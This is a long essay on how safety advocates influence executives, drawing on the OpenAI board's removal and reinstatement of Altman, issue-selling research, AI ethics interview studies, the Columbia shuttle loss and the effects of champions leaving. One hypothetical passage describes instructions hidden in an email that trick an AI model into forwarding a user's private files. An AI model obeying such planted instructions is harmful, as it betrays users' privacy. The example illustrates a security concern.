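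The removal began with personal standing. Helen Toner, then a director, testified that a starting point was Ilya Sutskever confiding his concerns, Newsday reported. Sutskever was a co-founder, the chief scientist and a director. In the *Videotaped Deposition of Ilya Sutskever* (2025), he said that he hadn't dealt with Toner or her fellow director Tasha McCauley often in 2023. They took him seriously anyway. Along with Adam D'Angelo, the third independent director, they discussed his concerns with him and asked him for supporting screenshots.

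He sent them a 52-page memo accusing Altman of lying to executives and setting them against each other. He thought the right response was "termination". He didn't send the memo to Altman because he feared Altman "would just find a way to make [the discussions] disappear".

The other directors would probably have taken longer to listen to a stranger with the same complaint. But Sutskever's board seat also gave him a natural reason to talk to them, so the effects of his standing and his post are hard to separate here.

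Most or all of the screenshots came from Murati, then chief technology officer. The Star's *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026) reported Sutskever's testimony that he and Murati had discussed removing Altman "for a long time". In Aghion and Tirole's terms, the directors had the formal authority, but they knew little at first hand and relied on Sutskever, who relied on Murati. She may therefore have had a good deal of real authority over the decision, although she wasn't on the board.

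The deposition also shows why perfect knowledge is a generous assumption. One part of the memo rested on Murati's claim that Altman had misled her about a model's safety review. Sutskever hadn't asked the lawyer whose opinion was in dispute, and he didn't know whether the model had gone through the review. He testified that he had fully believed Murati and had since learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge". Murati may still have been right. Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust* (2026) reported her testimony that Altman told different people opposite things. Altman denied trying to deceive the board and said there had been "misunderstandings", according to ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates*.

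After the firing, the directors had the right to choose a chief executive but couldn't get the company to accept their choice. They appointed Murati on an interim basis and then Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the streaming site Twitch who had never worked at OpenAI. This was close to a real stranger test. Shear held the post but couldn't win the staff's support, and most employees threatened to leave. Executives told the directors that OpenAI would be destroyed if Altman didn't return. By Sutskever's account, they added that the company's destruction would be inconsistent with its mission, and Toner replied to the effect that it would be consistent.

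Altman, meanwhile, faced something like the no-post test. He had no formal authority over anyone at OpenAI, but he could still text Murati to ask whether things were moving in a good or bad direction. Fortune (2026) reported from the trial that she replied, "Sam this is very bad." Within days the directors agreed to take him back, and most of them gave up their seats. Sutskever voted for his return and said he regretted his part in the firing.

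This test doesn't fully separate personal standing from formal power, though. Altman had been out of his post for only a few days, and he had built much of his standing while he held it. Employees also knew he might soon be in charge of their careers again, so he probably kept some of his reward power.

Staff may also have been protecting their own interests, since they held equity whose value depended on the company surviving. Sutskever testified that he wasn't worried about his own stake at the time, though it was worth about $7 billion by May 2026, according to CTech's *Ilya Sutskever reveals $7 billion OpenAI fortune during trial*. "Staff loyalty" was probably a mixture of admiration, self-interest and fear that the company would collapse.

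Toner told the court that the episode had no single cause and described a "pattern of behavior" involving Altman's honesty, candour and resistance to board oversight. An advocate of caution could reasonably care about all of these, because a board can't oversee safety if the chief executive misleads it. An equally cautious person could have wanted Altman back, fearing that a collapse would scatter OpenAI's researchers among less careful companies. The record therefore doesn't simply show speed defeating safety. Informal influence clearly helped to start the challenge to the chief executive and then to defeat it, so it doesn't inherently favour caution.

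Aghion and Tirole's basic model explains Altman's firing better than its reversal. It accounts for influence that comes from knowing more than the person in charge, but it leaves out a subordinate's option to quit. The employees were influential because the directors couldn't run an AI company without them. They didn't need to know more than the directors about whether Altman had lied.

The directors could have tried to learn in advance whom the staff would follow. Krackhardt and Hanson recommend examining the trust network before any major change, and removing a chief executive surely counts as one. Sutskever testified that the process was rushed and that the directors lacked experience in board matters. If they had understood the staff better, they might still have decided to remove Altman, but they would have known that the vote was unlikely to settle the matter. They relied heavily on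 Sutskever and Murati, both of whom signed the employees' letter calling for Altman's return.

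## How advocates of caution get executives to act

Executives can't act on a warning they haven't noticed. In an AI lab, they also have to deal with launch dates, hiring, the computing budget and competitors' recent releases, so they can overlook a safety team's concern about a new model even if nobody has argued against it.

Organizational researchers call the effort to win leaders' attention "issue selling." Jane Dutton and Susan Ashford argued in *Selling Issues to Top Management* (1993) that leaders have too little attention for all of an organization's problems, so somebody has to persuade them that a particular one matters. Their theory focuses on middle managers, who often see trouble before their bosses do but can't commit the organization to acting on it. Most safety researchers at AI labs are in a similar position, even if they manage nobody.

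### The seller's choices

Suppose Ana is a researcher with no formal safety role. She finds that an attacker can hide instructions in an email that trick her company's new AI assistant into forwarding the user's private files. The launch is three weeks away, and a proper fix would take five. She has several choices to make about how to persuade executives to address the problem.

One way advocates of caution get executives to act is by choosing how to frame a problem. An advocate can accurately describe the same flaw as a danger to users, a legal risk or a product defect, but each description sends the problem to different people. The lawyers might be satisfied with a new warning in the terms of service. The product team might block the one trick that exposed the flaw and not look for others. A frame that gets executives' attention can therefore also narrow the problem to something they can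 deal with easily.

Ana can also connect the flaw to something the executives already want. If the sales team hopes to sign up hospitals, she can point out that no hospital will buy an assistant that leaks files. This gains her some powerful allies, but if the hospital deal falls through, the executives may think there is no longer a reason for the delay.

Ana then has to decide whom to bring. An executive will find it harder to dismiss her as a lone worrier if the head of security agrees with her. But the more people she consults, the more likely the product manager is to hear about the flaw from someone else and feel ambushed.

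A private conversation makes it easier for an executive to change course without embarrassment. But it leaves no record, so the executive can forget about it. A formal report is harder to ignore, but may make people defensive, particularly if it reaches their boss before it reaches them.

Timing is difficult because evidence of a problem is seldom available while the problem is still easy to fix. Six months earlier, the engineers could have redesigned the assistant with little work, but Ana would have had only a hunch. Now she can demonstrate a working attack, but the fix she is requesting would take much more work.

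Whatever she chooses, Ana risks some of her credibility. If the flaw turns out to be minor, she will have used up what Hollander called idiosyncrasy credit. Even if she is right, the product team will have missed its launch date and may remember that she caused the delay.

### What managers say they do

Dutton and Ashford later worked with two other researchers to find out how managers go about this. The study appeared in 2001, and MIT Sloan Management Review's *Issue Selling in the Organization* summarizes it. The researchers asked 42 midlevel managers at a nonprofit hospital to describe times when they had tried to draw top managers' attention to an issue, whether or not the attempt succeeded. The issues included stale practices, budgets, and staff and patient safety. From 82 accounts, the researchers identified three groups of moves:

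- Packaging moves concern how the seller presents the issue, for example by making the case in the form of a business plan or connecting it to other goals.
- Involvement moves bring in peers and superiors, either formally or informally.
- Process moves include using official channels, studying the subject before speaking up, and judging when to persist.

The managers also had to know whom to approach in their own hospital, how people there normally raised problems and what the leaders were trying to achieve. A newcomer could copy a predecessor's slides without knowing any of this.

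The accounts are all managers' recollections from one organization, and someone whose proposal succeeded may remember an ordinary conversation as a clever tactic. Hospital executives are also used to hearing about safety problems from staff, so they may be easier to persuade to act cautiously than executives at a company racing to release a product.

Many people decide not to raise their concerns with executives. In *Reading the Wind* (1997), Dutton, Ashford and colleagues asked middle managers what they considered before raising an issue with top management. The managers most often named leaders' willingness to listen and a supportive culture as good signs, and they saw fear of negative consequences as a bad sign. An executive with a reputation for not listening may therefore receive few warnings and conclude that there isn't much to worry about.

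This fear is partly about image. In *Out on a climb*, Ashford, Rothbard and colleagues (1998) analyzed survey responses from more than a thousand female managers about raising gender equity at work. The women were more willing to raise the issue if they expected to succeed, and less willing if they expected it to damage their image. Both expectations depended on how supportive they thought the organization was and how good their relationship with the decision-makers was. The survey measured willingness, so it doesn't show how many of the women raised the issue.

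*Red Light, Green Light* (2002) tested some of the same cues in an experiment, so it is better evidence of cause and effect. The researchers varied what female managers learned about an organization, including its demographic patterns and the qualities of its top managers. An exclusive culture had the largest effect on the women's willingness to raise gender equity as an issue.

Raising AI safety at work is probably more like raising gender equity than a hospital budget, because colleagues may start to see the person who does it as a campaigner. A researcher who reports a bug in a safety filter runs little risk of this, but if one tells the chief executive that the whole company is moving too fast, people may come to expect the same speech at every meeting and stop listening for anything new.

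Some sellers get better with practice. Howard-Grenville (2007), in *Developing Issue-Selling Effectiveness over Time*, followed people at a high-tech manufacturer who wanted engineers to consider the environment when designing new manufacturing processes. Using interviews, documents and observation covering six years, she found that the group's moves changed considerably as its members learned from earlier attempts and built up assets they could use in later ones. They were most effective when their moves fitted how their audience already understood its own work.

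A failed attempt might therefore be worth making if it teaches a safety team how the product engineers think. But six years is a long time in AI, and a team whose leaders and contacts keep changing, as OpenAI's have, may never get to its fifth attempt. Howard-Grenville also studied only one company, and a group that had failed completely might not have lasted long enough to be studied for six years.

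### Champions of inventions

Research on champions began with people who wanted their organizations to do something new. Drawing on military inventions, Donald Schön argued in *Champions for Radical New Inventions* (1963) that a new idea "either finds a champion or dies". Organizations resist radical change, and he didn't think ordinary support was enough to overcome this. The champion had to adopt the idea as his own, promote it through informal contacts and be willing to risk his position and reputation on it.

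*Champions of Technological Innovation* (Howell and Higgins, 1990) compared 25 champions with 25 similar people who weren't champions. The champions took more risks, tried to influence others more often and used a wider variety of tactics. They also behaved more like transformational leaders, who inspire people with a vision instead of trading rewards for effort.

The comparison describes what champions are like, but not whether their ideas are good, since someone with a terrible idea can also be bold, persistent and inspiring. It also doesn't prove that using more tactics makes an idea succeed, because people may try harder when they see an idea catching on.

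Champions of caution need the same persistence as inventors, but their position differs in at least two ways. An inventor asks the organization for resources to make something, whereas a safety champion often asks colleagues to give up or postpone something they have already made. Safety champions also have a harder time showing results, because a disaster prevented by a delay isn't visible in the way that a million new users are.

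### Getting credit for something that didn't happen

A simple calculation shows how hard it is to learn from the absence of disasters. Suppose a lab adds a safeguard that its safety team believes will cut the yearly chance of a serious incident from 5% to 2%. The chief executive initially thinks it equally likely that the team is right and that the safeguard does nothing.

A year then passes without an incident. This had a 98% chance of happening if the safeguard works and a 95% chance if it doesn't. The chief executive's confidence in the safeguard should therefore be

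0.98 / (0.98 + 0.95) = 51%,

which is hardly any change from 50%. After ten quiet years, if each year's risk is independent, it should be

0.98¹⁰ / (0.98¹⁰ + 0.95¹⁰) = 58%.

An incident in the first year, however, would cut it to 0.02 / (0.02 + 0.05) = 29%. A single failure would hurt the safety team's reputation more than ten quiet years would help it, even if the team had been right all along.

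An executive is right to give the safety team little credit for a year without incidents, because it is weak evidence that the team prevented any. A product champion who promises 20% more sign-ups can persuade executives much more easily, because the company can check the result by the end of the quarter.

Interviews with people who do related work in technology companies suggest that it is hard to show the value of preventing harm. *Minimum Viable Ethics* (Ahlawat, Winecoff and Mayer, 2024) found that AI ethics staff had trouble showing what harm they had prevented even when a product team accepted their changes, which made it harder to keep their funding. In *Where Responsible AI meets Reality* (Rakova, Yang and colleagues, 2021), most participants complained that no metric captured the true impact of their work. Their employers mostly measured them on work that brought in revenue. Some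 participants tried to make a financial case for their work by arguing that fixing a problem before launch costs much less than fixing it afterwards.

Executives sometimes demand proof that nobody could provide. *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (Ali, Christin and colleagues, 2023) includes an intern's account of being asked to show that his company, which depended on user engagement, would lose more money by leaving its platform alone than by slowing it down. He never saw evidence that concrete while he worked there, and without it the company kept favoring engagement.

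A safety team can partly avoid the problem by testing the safeguard directly. If 60 out of 200 simulated attacks succeed without it and only 4 succeed with it, the team can show the chief executive that result the same afternoon. But the test covers only the attacks the team thought of. It also doesn't show that anyone would have attacked the company, so an executive can accept the result and still think the safeguard wasn't worth a delay.

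Metrics can also be misleading. Some participants in Rakova and colleagues' study thought inappropriate metrics were a bigger threat than having none. For instance, if a lab rewards its safety staff for the number of flaws they find, it may get a long list of minor ones.

### What AI ethics workers found when they tried

The same three interview studies come closest to direct evidence on how advocates of caution influence AI products. Their participants mostly worked on harms such as unfair treatment of minorities, toxic content and misinformation.

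| Study | When | Participants | Sources of influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rakova and colleagues | Late 2019 | 26 people at 19 organizations | Seniority, trusted contacts, fear of bad publicity |
| Ali and colleagues | About 2022 | 25 people, mostly current or former AI ethics staff | Relationships, allies in middle management, arguments about product quality |
| Ahlawat and colleagues | February to July 2023 | 26 people at 8 companies | Regulation, product quality, crises, backing from executives |

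Ali and colleagues also spent about 40 hours in 2022 observing public talks, conferences and webinars, not meetings inside companies. They contacted more than 150 people to get their 25 interviews. Many declined because of non-disclosure agreements or advice from company lawyers, so the people with the most sensitive stories may be missing from the sample.

Participants generally found that colleagues liked the idea of their work, but trouble began when a recommendation threatened a launch. Ethics staff usually had no authority to require a change, so they had to get a product manager to agree to it. One person, whom Ali and colleagues call Dave, would find out who had the most influence on a product team and make sure that person was in the room when he presented his results. Another, Kate, hardly ever used the words "ethics" or "fairness" with engineers, and instead told them she was there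 to help make a better product.

Kate frames ethics as product quality, which has the drawback that Ana faced earlier. It is hard to win support for fixing a problem that doesn't make the product worse for most of its users. Ahlawat and colleagues found that projects affecting small groups of users were difficult to justify for this reason. One product manager told them there was "virtually no way" to get a fairness project started if it hurt the product and posed no legal risk in the near future. The "minimum viable ethics" of their title is the narrow set of measures that teams can still justify under these conditions.

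Legal arguments worked best with executives. One participant said that a single lawyer calling something a legal requirement overrides any amount of disagreement from executives. An ethics worker who gets a lawyer to agree has formal authority behind her and no longer has to convince the executive. But staff who rely on legal arguments may end up working mainly on legal compliance. Some participants said their teams already had, which left less time for issues such as whether users could understand or control what a system did to them.

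A crisis could also give ethics staff more power, but only temporarily. When a product had attracted bad press or was clearly hurting people, companies let them act quickly and make changes they normally couldn't. During one high-risk period, an engineer developed a way to distinguish types of sensitive content, which later grew into a broader project. A safety team that already has a finished proposal can probably achieve more during a crisis than one that starts writing when the crisis begins. By then, however, somebody has usually been harmed, as Hugging Face had been before OpenAI decided to rewrite its framework.

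Without a law or a crisis to help them, participants depended on particular people. Several of Rakova and colleagues' interviewees said others listened to their concerns because of their seniority. Whether they could resolve a conflict often depended on whom they trusted and who trusted them. Ahlawat and colleagues' participants said the support of individual leaders brought ethics teams money and staff, and helped them win arguments with product managers. One participant said the teams' work could be "wiped out overnight" if the people in power lost interest.

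Ali and colleagues say that reorganizations could also break up these relationships, which had taken ethics staff a long time to build. The intern who had looked for proof of lost revenue had three bosses in three months, and he couldn't get at company knowledge that might have kept him from repeating projects others had tried. The claim about relationships is plausible, but the paper's detailed evidence on lost knowledge comes from this one intern, who would have had few contacts to lose.

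Speaking up could also be risky. Dave had started the AI ethics work at his previous company, and left because he expected to be the one who would have to blow the whistle if a serious problem appeared near a launch. He saw no protection for anyone in that position. Many participants thought the pressure was worse for colleagues from marginalized backgrounds, who were often the most committed to the work. These accounts fit what Ashford and colleagues found about image risk, although ethics workers may also fear for their careers.

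### When the policy is followed and nothing changes

Ali and colleagues explain much of this as decoupling, a lasting gap between an organization's stated policy and what it does or achieves. The idea comes from research on how organizations respond to outside pressure. For example, a school might adopt a new teaching policy to satisfy its critics while its teachers carry on as before.

Practice can also be decoupled from results. Teachers might follow the new policy in every lesson without the children learning any more. Ali and colleagues think AI ethics is especially prone to this kind of decoupling, because its results are hard to measure and the pressure for it comes largely from outside the company's main business.

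Either kind of decoupling could happen at an AI lab. If the lab's framework requires a test that nobody runs, the gap is between policy and practice, and a compliance officer can find it by asking for the report. But the lab might run every required test, file every report and still launch each model on the planned date with the planned safeguards. A compliance officer would find nothing wrong in that case, but a safety champion might ask whether any test result had ever changed a decision.

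Ahlawat and colleagues describe an applied scientist who was brought in to reduce the harms of an important new product. The scientist had been told that it would ship in three months and that "it doesn't matter what you find or what you think," even though the company had well-defined AI ethics guidelines and release procedures. Across the companies in the study, ethics staff had far more control over measuring problems than over fixing them. Product teams have little reason to resist measurement because it doesn't delay a launch.

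Formal procedures can still help. Ahlawat and colleagues found that established release processes gave ethics staff a stronger position in negotiations, even if product teams made the final decision. A few participants in Ali and colleagues' study worked at companies where a committee had to approve sensitive products, and they generally liked the arrangement. Decoupling can also be unintentional. An executive may sincerely want a safety team without realizing that its findings always arrive too late to use.

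Some people who did this work wanted to go further. At a workshop run by Rakova and colleagues, 13 small groups discussed how to improve an imaginary AI company. Several groups recommended that people at many levels, from ordinary employees to the board, should be able to veto an AI system, and that nobody should be able to overrule them. The participants were conference attendees with a particular interest in responsible AI, so they were probably more likely than most people to favor a veto. They also didn't have to work under the rules they proposed. If anyone at a lab could permanently stop a project, harmless projects might be blocked too.

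All of these interviews took place before OpenAI or Anthropic had published its safety framework, and mostly concerned ethics staff at established technology companies. Nobody appears to have published a comparable study of frontier safety teams since, so it is uncertain how far the findings apply to them. Frontier safety researchers may find executives easier to persuade, because the chief executives of these labs talk about catastrophic risks themselves and the frameworks ensure that someone reads the test results. But an ethics team can earn credit by counting offensive chatbot replies before and after a change. A team working on bioweapons can't earn credit this way, because catastrophes are much rarer.

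### Rodney Rocha and the space shuttle Columbia

The loss of the space shuttle Columbia in 2003 is a useful test of these ideas because investigators could check people's memories against emails and meeting records. The main source is the report of the Columbia Accident Investigation Board (2003), an independent group that examined the physical cause and NASA's decisions.

Columbia took off on January 16. About 82 seconds later, a piece of insulating foam broke off its fuel tank and hit the left wing. Engineers saw the impact on film the next day, but no camera had a clear view of the damage. The foam had made a hole in the front edge of the wing. When Columbia re-entered the atmosphere on February 1, hot gas entered through the hole and the shuttle broke apart, killing all seven astronauts.

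Rodney Rocha was a NASA engineer who co-chaired the team assessing the impact. His team wanted the military to photograph the wing in orbit. On January 21, he emailed a manager in NASA's engineering directorate to ask, "Can we petition (beg) for outside agency assistance?" The manager later told him that the shuttle program would not request the pictures.

Two other requests reached the Defense Department on January 22, when two more senior managers contacted it directly after hearing from worried colleagues. Linda Ham, who chaired the team managing the mission, heard about this and tried to find out who needed the pictures by asking several managers whether they had a requirement for them. None did, but she didn't ask Rocha's team. NASA withdrew its request that same day.

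Rocha's team then learned that it had to show a "mandatory need" for the pictures. Its members weren't sure what that meant. They also wanted the pictures to find out how bad the damage was, but couldn't get them without first showing that it was bad.

Rocha wrote an angry email that said the decision bordered on irresponsible and cited NASA's own safety posters, which read, "If it's not safe, say so." He showed it to a colleague but never sent it, because he didn't want to go over his managers' heads. He did discuss the pictures with someone in mission operations, who asked a flight director about them and was again told no.

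On January 24, the team presented its analysis. It had found no threat to the shuttle, but the analysis rested on uncertain assumptions about where the foam had hit and how hard. A manager's summary for Ham's team included little of this uncertainty, and Ham's team treated the damage as something to repair after the landing.

Rocha had found allies, used both official and informal channels, and persisted after the first refusal, all of which are moves described in issue-selling theory. It is unclear whether he lacked standing, the right channel or authority.

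More standing would probably have helped Rocha. He said in a television interview later that year that he had felt too far below Ham to confront her. An engineer whom Ham knew and trusted might have phoned her directly, and she might have asked him the questions that she asked other managers. But the two managers who contacted the military had more rank than Rocha and knew whom to call, and Ham still stopped them within hours.

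Rocha's choice of channel did more damage, because he sent his request through the engineering department instead of the mission's chain of command. The board found that this led managers to see it as something the engineers would like to have rather than something the flight urgently needed. The choice of channel also helps explain why Ham couldn't find the people who wanted the pictures. Issue-selling theory mostly assumes that the leader knows who is raising the issue, but Ham was still looking for that person and asked the wrong people.

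Lack of authority is the strongest candidate explanation for why Rocha's team didn't get photographs of the shuttle. If the team had been entitled to order them, it wouldn't have mattered whether Ham knew Rocha or how he had sent his email. The rule about a "mandatory need" made the people who were worried prove their case before they could collect the evidence, while Ham didn't have to show that the shuttle was safe without the pictures.

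NASA did have safety staff with a place in the relevant meetings, but the board found that they were largely passive and went along with the analysis when they should have questioned it. Giving Rocha's powers to the safety office might therefore have achieved nothing, because the authority had to go to people who were worried enough to use it.

It is easy to be unfair to Ham in hindsight. Foam had hit shuttles on many earlier flights, and all of them had come home. The engineers' own analysis didn't predict a disaster. Pictures taken from the ground or from a satellite might also have missed the hole, but they would have cost little compared with what was at stake. At the board's request, NASA studied whether a second shuttle could have rescued the crew and concluded that a rescue would have been difficult but feasible if managers had known about the damage early enough.

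Rocha needed only enough power to find out whether his fears were justified, which is much less than the power to end the mission. NASA could have given him that much without letting engineers overrule the people in charge of the flight. OpenAI's SAG has a version of this power, since it can call for deeper tests, but it can't command the resources to run them.

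## What is lost when a champion leaves and the post is refilled

Suppose Ana, who chairs a lab's advisory safety committee, resigns and the lab appoints Ben. He is as competent as she was and has the same written powers. Anyone who thinks the lab has still lost something needs four premises:

1. Some of Ana's influence belonged to her and not to her post.
2. That part doesn't pass to Ben when he takes over.
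3. Ben can't rebuild it before important decisions fall due.
4. Nobody and nothing else supplies it.

If all four are true, the lab will make some important decisions with less pressure for caution than if Ana had stayed. Those decisions needn't be worse, since Ana may have been wrong about the risks.

Each premise can also be partly true. Say 60% of Ana's influence was personal, 80% of that doesn't pass to Ben, he hasn't rebuilt 70% of what he didn't inherit by the next launch, and colleagues make up half of that gap. The lab then goes into the launch without 0.6 × 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.5, or about 17%, of Ana's influence.

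These figures are invented, and nobody could measure the real ones, especially if Ana's influence depended on having both her standing and her post. But the calculation shows that the loss is large only if all four premises are mostly true.

### Five things a champion may take away

Ana's personal influence could have come from several sources, and some are easier to hand over than others.

The departing champion has unwritten knowledge, such as which biology test gives misleadingly low scores on an unfinished model and which engineer to call when the monitoring data look odd. She can put much of this in a handover note, but not what she doesn't realize she knows. Her successor can phone her with questions for a while, unless she has joined a competitor and can no longer discuss the lab's models.

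She also has relationships. Engineers tell her about a botched test before they write it up, and the chief executive answers her messages at weekends. Ana can introduce Ben to these people, and his post gets him into the same meetings, but they will decide whether to confide in him.

Ana's credibility comes from warnings that turned out to be right. Ben has no such record at this lab, though holding a respected post gives him some credibility. He also has no history of false alarms there. If the last three delays Ana requested turned up no problems, the chief executive may take Ben's first request more seriously than he would have taken her fourth.

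Ana may also attract and keep staff. Some researchers joined the lab to work with her, and a few may leave when she does. Each of them would take knowledge and relationships too, so the lab can lose much more than one person's influence. Ben may also attract good people, but he has to recruit and train them first.

Persistence is harder to classify. Suppose Ana has complained about the same weak safeguard at every quarterly review for two years, though no rule required it. Ben might read the minutes, see that executives have rejected the complaint seven times and reasonably conclude that the matter is settled. In *Promising approaches to support sustained colorectal cancer screening promotion strategies*, a health official describes clinic champions as the people who "make sure that everybody is still thinking about it". Ana can't hand over her persistence, but Ben may be persistent himself,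 and with a list of her unresolved objections he would at least know which issues to keep raising.

The second premise is therefore most plausible for relationships and credibility, because both depend on what other people believe about Ana. It is least plausible for knowledge she can write down.

### What colleagues lose

The first premise is hard to test by comparing a lab before and after a champion resigns. Ana may have resigned because executives had stopped listening to her. If so, she had lost her influence before she left, and the comparison would make that loss look like a result of her departure when it was the cause.

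In *Turnover, social capital losses, and performance* (2005), Shaw, Duffy and colleagues tried to separate the loss of relationships from the other effects of turnover at 38 restaurants in one chain. They measured how many people left, how much performance each restaurant lost because those people no longer did their own jobs, and how much social capital went with them. Social capital is the value held in working relationships, such as access, trust and the flow of information.

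Losses of social capital helped explain differences in the restaurants' performance even after the researchers controlled for the other two measures. This fits the first premise well, because it means performance could fall by different amounts at two restaurants that lost the same number of equally good workers, depending on whom those workers were connected to.

The damage was clearer in restaurants where overall turnover was low. Perhaps people who work together for years come to rely on particular colleagues, while a restaurant with constant turnover has fewer strong relationships to lose. If AI labs are similar, one departure may do the most harm at a lab where departures are rare. A lab that changes its safety leaders every few months might notice little difference each time because it has already lost most of the value of those relationships.

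Shaw and colleagues had also expected the density of a restaurant's network to alter the effect, but their data didn't support this. The study can't fully rule out a common cause, since a bad manager could drive away both customers and well-connected staff. The findings give only indirect support to claims about safety champions, because a restaurant's performance depends largely on people coordinating during a busy shift, which is different from getting an executive to heed an unwelcome warning.

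Studying sudden deaths helps separate the effect of losing a colleague from the reasons people leave. In *Superstar Extinction*, Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Wang (2008) identified 112 eminent life scientists who died suddenly while still doing research, at an average age of 57. They traced 5,267 medical school faculty members who had written papers with them, and matched almost all of these coauthors with similar scientists whose own eminent coauthor had lived.

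After a star's death, the coauthors' output fell by about 8% compared with the matched scientists, with each paper weighted by how often other researchers cited its journal. Some decline was inevitable because the coauthors could no longer start new papers with the star. But their output without the star also fell, by about 5%. The loss grew over time, became statistically significant only after three or four years and showed no sign of recovery.

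The average star had 47 coauthors, so an 8% decline adds up to roughly the output of four average coauthors. Most of them weren't working with the star when the star died, and on average their last joint paper was nine years old. A lab that looked only at Ana's immediate team might therefore miss part of the effect of losing her.

Azoulay and colleagues then tried to work out what the coauthors had lost. The losses were especially large, an estimated 12.2%, among coauthors whose research topics overlapped most with the star's. The researchers found no significant sign that the coauthors of well-connected stars suffered most, as they should have if the stars had mattered because they got their friends grants and introductions. The researchers concluded that the coauthors had mainly lost a source of ideas.

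This counts against the idea that a safety champion's main asset is access to the chief executive. But it was a fairly weak test of access, since only about 5 of the 112 stars had sat on a federal grant panel in the previous five years, and the study couldn't rule out that stars had influenced journal editors. Access probably matters more in an AI lab, because a safety researcher may have only one chief executive to persuade, while a scientist whose paper is rejected by one journal can send it to another.

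*Superstar Extinction* also provides some evidence about replacements. About 12% of the coauthors worked at the star's institution, where a new hire would have helped them most. They fared about the same as coauthors elsewhere, which suggests that refilling the post didn't restore what they had lost. The evidence is weak because these coauthors may have lost more to begin with, such as the star's help in getting laboratory space, and a good replacement could have offset the extra loss.

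*Attack Resilience of the Evolving Scientific Collaboration Network* found less disruption. It compared the collaborators of eminent scientists who had died suddenly with those of living ones, and found no difference in how the two groups' networks developed. Both results could be right, because people may find new collaborators at the usual rate and still lose what the old one knew.

A sudden death probably causes a greater loss than an ordinary resignation, because a champion who resigns can work out her notice, introduce her successor and answer questions afterwards. Even so, a person's value to colleagues clearly includes more than their direct work. Neither study measured anyone's influence over a decision, so applying the first premise to AI labs requires a further inference, though it seems a small one.

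### Hiring a star from outside

A lab might try to avoid the loss by replacing Ana with someone who already has a great reputation. Groysberg (2011) describes a common belief that an outstanding professional at Goldman Sachs can move to Morgan Stanley and do just as well.

*Can They Take it With Them?* (Groysberg and Nanda, 2004) studied research analysts at investment banks between 1988 and 1996. Star analysts who changed employers immediately did worse, and the decline lasted at least five years. In related research, 46% of analysts did poorly in the year after a move, and performance fell by about 20% on average.

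According to the later journal version of *Can They Take It With Them?*, stars who moved between equally capable firms did worse for two years, but those who moved to a more capable firm or brought teammates with them showed no significant decline.

Some of the decline may have been bad luck following good luck, because banks presumably like to hire analysts who have just had an excellent year. Luck alone doesn't easily explain why bringing teammates helped, though analysts who can persuade a team to follow them may be better analysts to begin with.

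If Ben comes from another company, he will probably need time to become as effective as his reputation suggests. This may be a bigger problem for him than for an analyst, because a safety lead gets very little done without colleagues' help, while clients can read an analyst's report whether or not her new colleagues trust her.

The same research also weakens the first premise. If analysts did well partly because of the banks they worked for, some of Ana's apparent influence probably came from the lab. She may have had an excellent deputy, for example, or engineers who were used to answering the committee's questions. These colleagues will still be there when Ben arrives, unless they leave with her.

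A famous outsider could also make existing staff less effective. IESE, a business school, summarizes research in which a firm's existing analysts did worse after it hired a star, and the decline was greater the higher the star's status. The researchers thought the stars took up resources their colleagues had been using and didn't share enough know-how to make up for it. At an AI lab, a new safety lead might take over the computing time that two less prominent researchers had been using to test safeguards.

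Promoting Ana's deputy would avoid some of these problems. The deputy already knows the engineers and has probably sat in on meetings with executives. But the lab would then have to replace the deputy, and executives may still see the new chair as Ana's assistant.

### How long it takes to catch up

Ben's disadvantage wouldn't matter much if he could overcome it before the next important decision. Suppose six people decide on launches, and Ana had a trusted tie to each of them. Ben starts with one tie, perhaps to someone he knows from a previous job, and gains another every two months. After t months he has

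1 + t/2

ties. He reaches six when t = 10, so catching up with Ana takes him ten months. If the lab has launches in months 2, 4 and 8, he goes into them with two, three and five ties.

Now suppose the lab changes the holder of the post every six months, and each newcomer starts with one tie. The number of ties climbs from one to four, then drops back to one when the next holder starts, for an average of 2.5. That is less than half the number the post had under Ana, even though every holder gains trust at the same rate as Ben. If delaying a launch takes five allies, no holder will ever have enough.

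How quickly a successor catches up depends heavily on how many ties they start with. If Ana persuades two of the decision-makers to trust Ben before she leaves, he starts with three ties and catches up in six months. A deputy who already had four ties would need only four months. Ben may also gain trust much faster than the formula predicts. If all six decision-makers see his first warning proved right, he could win over the five who don't yet trust him in a week.

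The decision-makers may leave too. If three of them leave when Ana does, she would have had only three ties left had she stayed, so Ben starts two ties behind her instead of five. This is another possible reason why the damage was clearer in restaurants with low overall turnover. The smaller gap doesn't mean that safety is better off, because the lab would have lost Ana's influence over those three people even if she had stayed.

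*Establishing and Sustaining a Culture of Evidence-Based Practice* describes a similar problem in Australian health care, where turnover among executives and senior staff interrupted the championing of a program in executive discussions. *Making implementation science more real* argues that clinical champions work partly through their existing contacts, so they can't be expected to have the same influence where staff turnover is high.

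Nobody appears to have measured how quickly a new safety lead wins executives' trust, so half a tie a month is a guess. In the nearest evidence, the star analysts who moved between equally capable firms took about two years to recover. Ten months therefore looks optimistic for an outsider, although that evidence is about performance rather than trust.

Important decisions can arrive sooner than that. OpenAI rated Astra as Critical within two months of its interim head of safety systems taking over. Ben would have had at most two ties by then, although a real successor promoted from inside might have had many more.

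A lab could reduce the problem by postponing its riskiest decisions until a new safety lead has settled in, but a company seems unlikely to wait ten months while its competitors release new models. The third premise is therefore plausible for an advisory post at a lab that launches often. It matters much less for a post with a veto, because Ben could use the veto without any allies.

### Who might step forward

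All of this assumes Ana's other colleagues will behave the same way after she leaves, but her departure might lead some of them to speak up.

Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin (2019) found a similar pattern in science in *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* They studied the narrow research fields in which 452 eminent life scientists had been active shortly before they died, and compared them with similar fields whose stars were still alive. After a death, papers by the star's collaborators fell by 20.7%, while papers by everyone else rose by 8.6%. Five years later, the increase fully offset the decline.

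Most of the growth came from people who had done little or no work in the field while the star was alive, and their papers were disproportionately likely to be highly cited. The stars don't seem to have kept them out by controlling money or journals, since in their last five years only three of the 452 sat on federal grant panels and another three edited journals. The researchers think outsiders were reluctant to challenge someone so eminent.

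Ana could have a similar effect on her colleagues without meaning to. Junior researchers may leave the worrying to her, or keep quiet about a risk she has dismissed. If one of them starts asking awkward questions after she leaves, the lab could pay attention to a danger Ana had missed.

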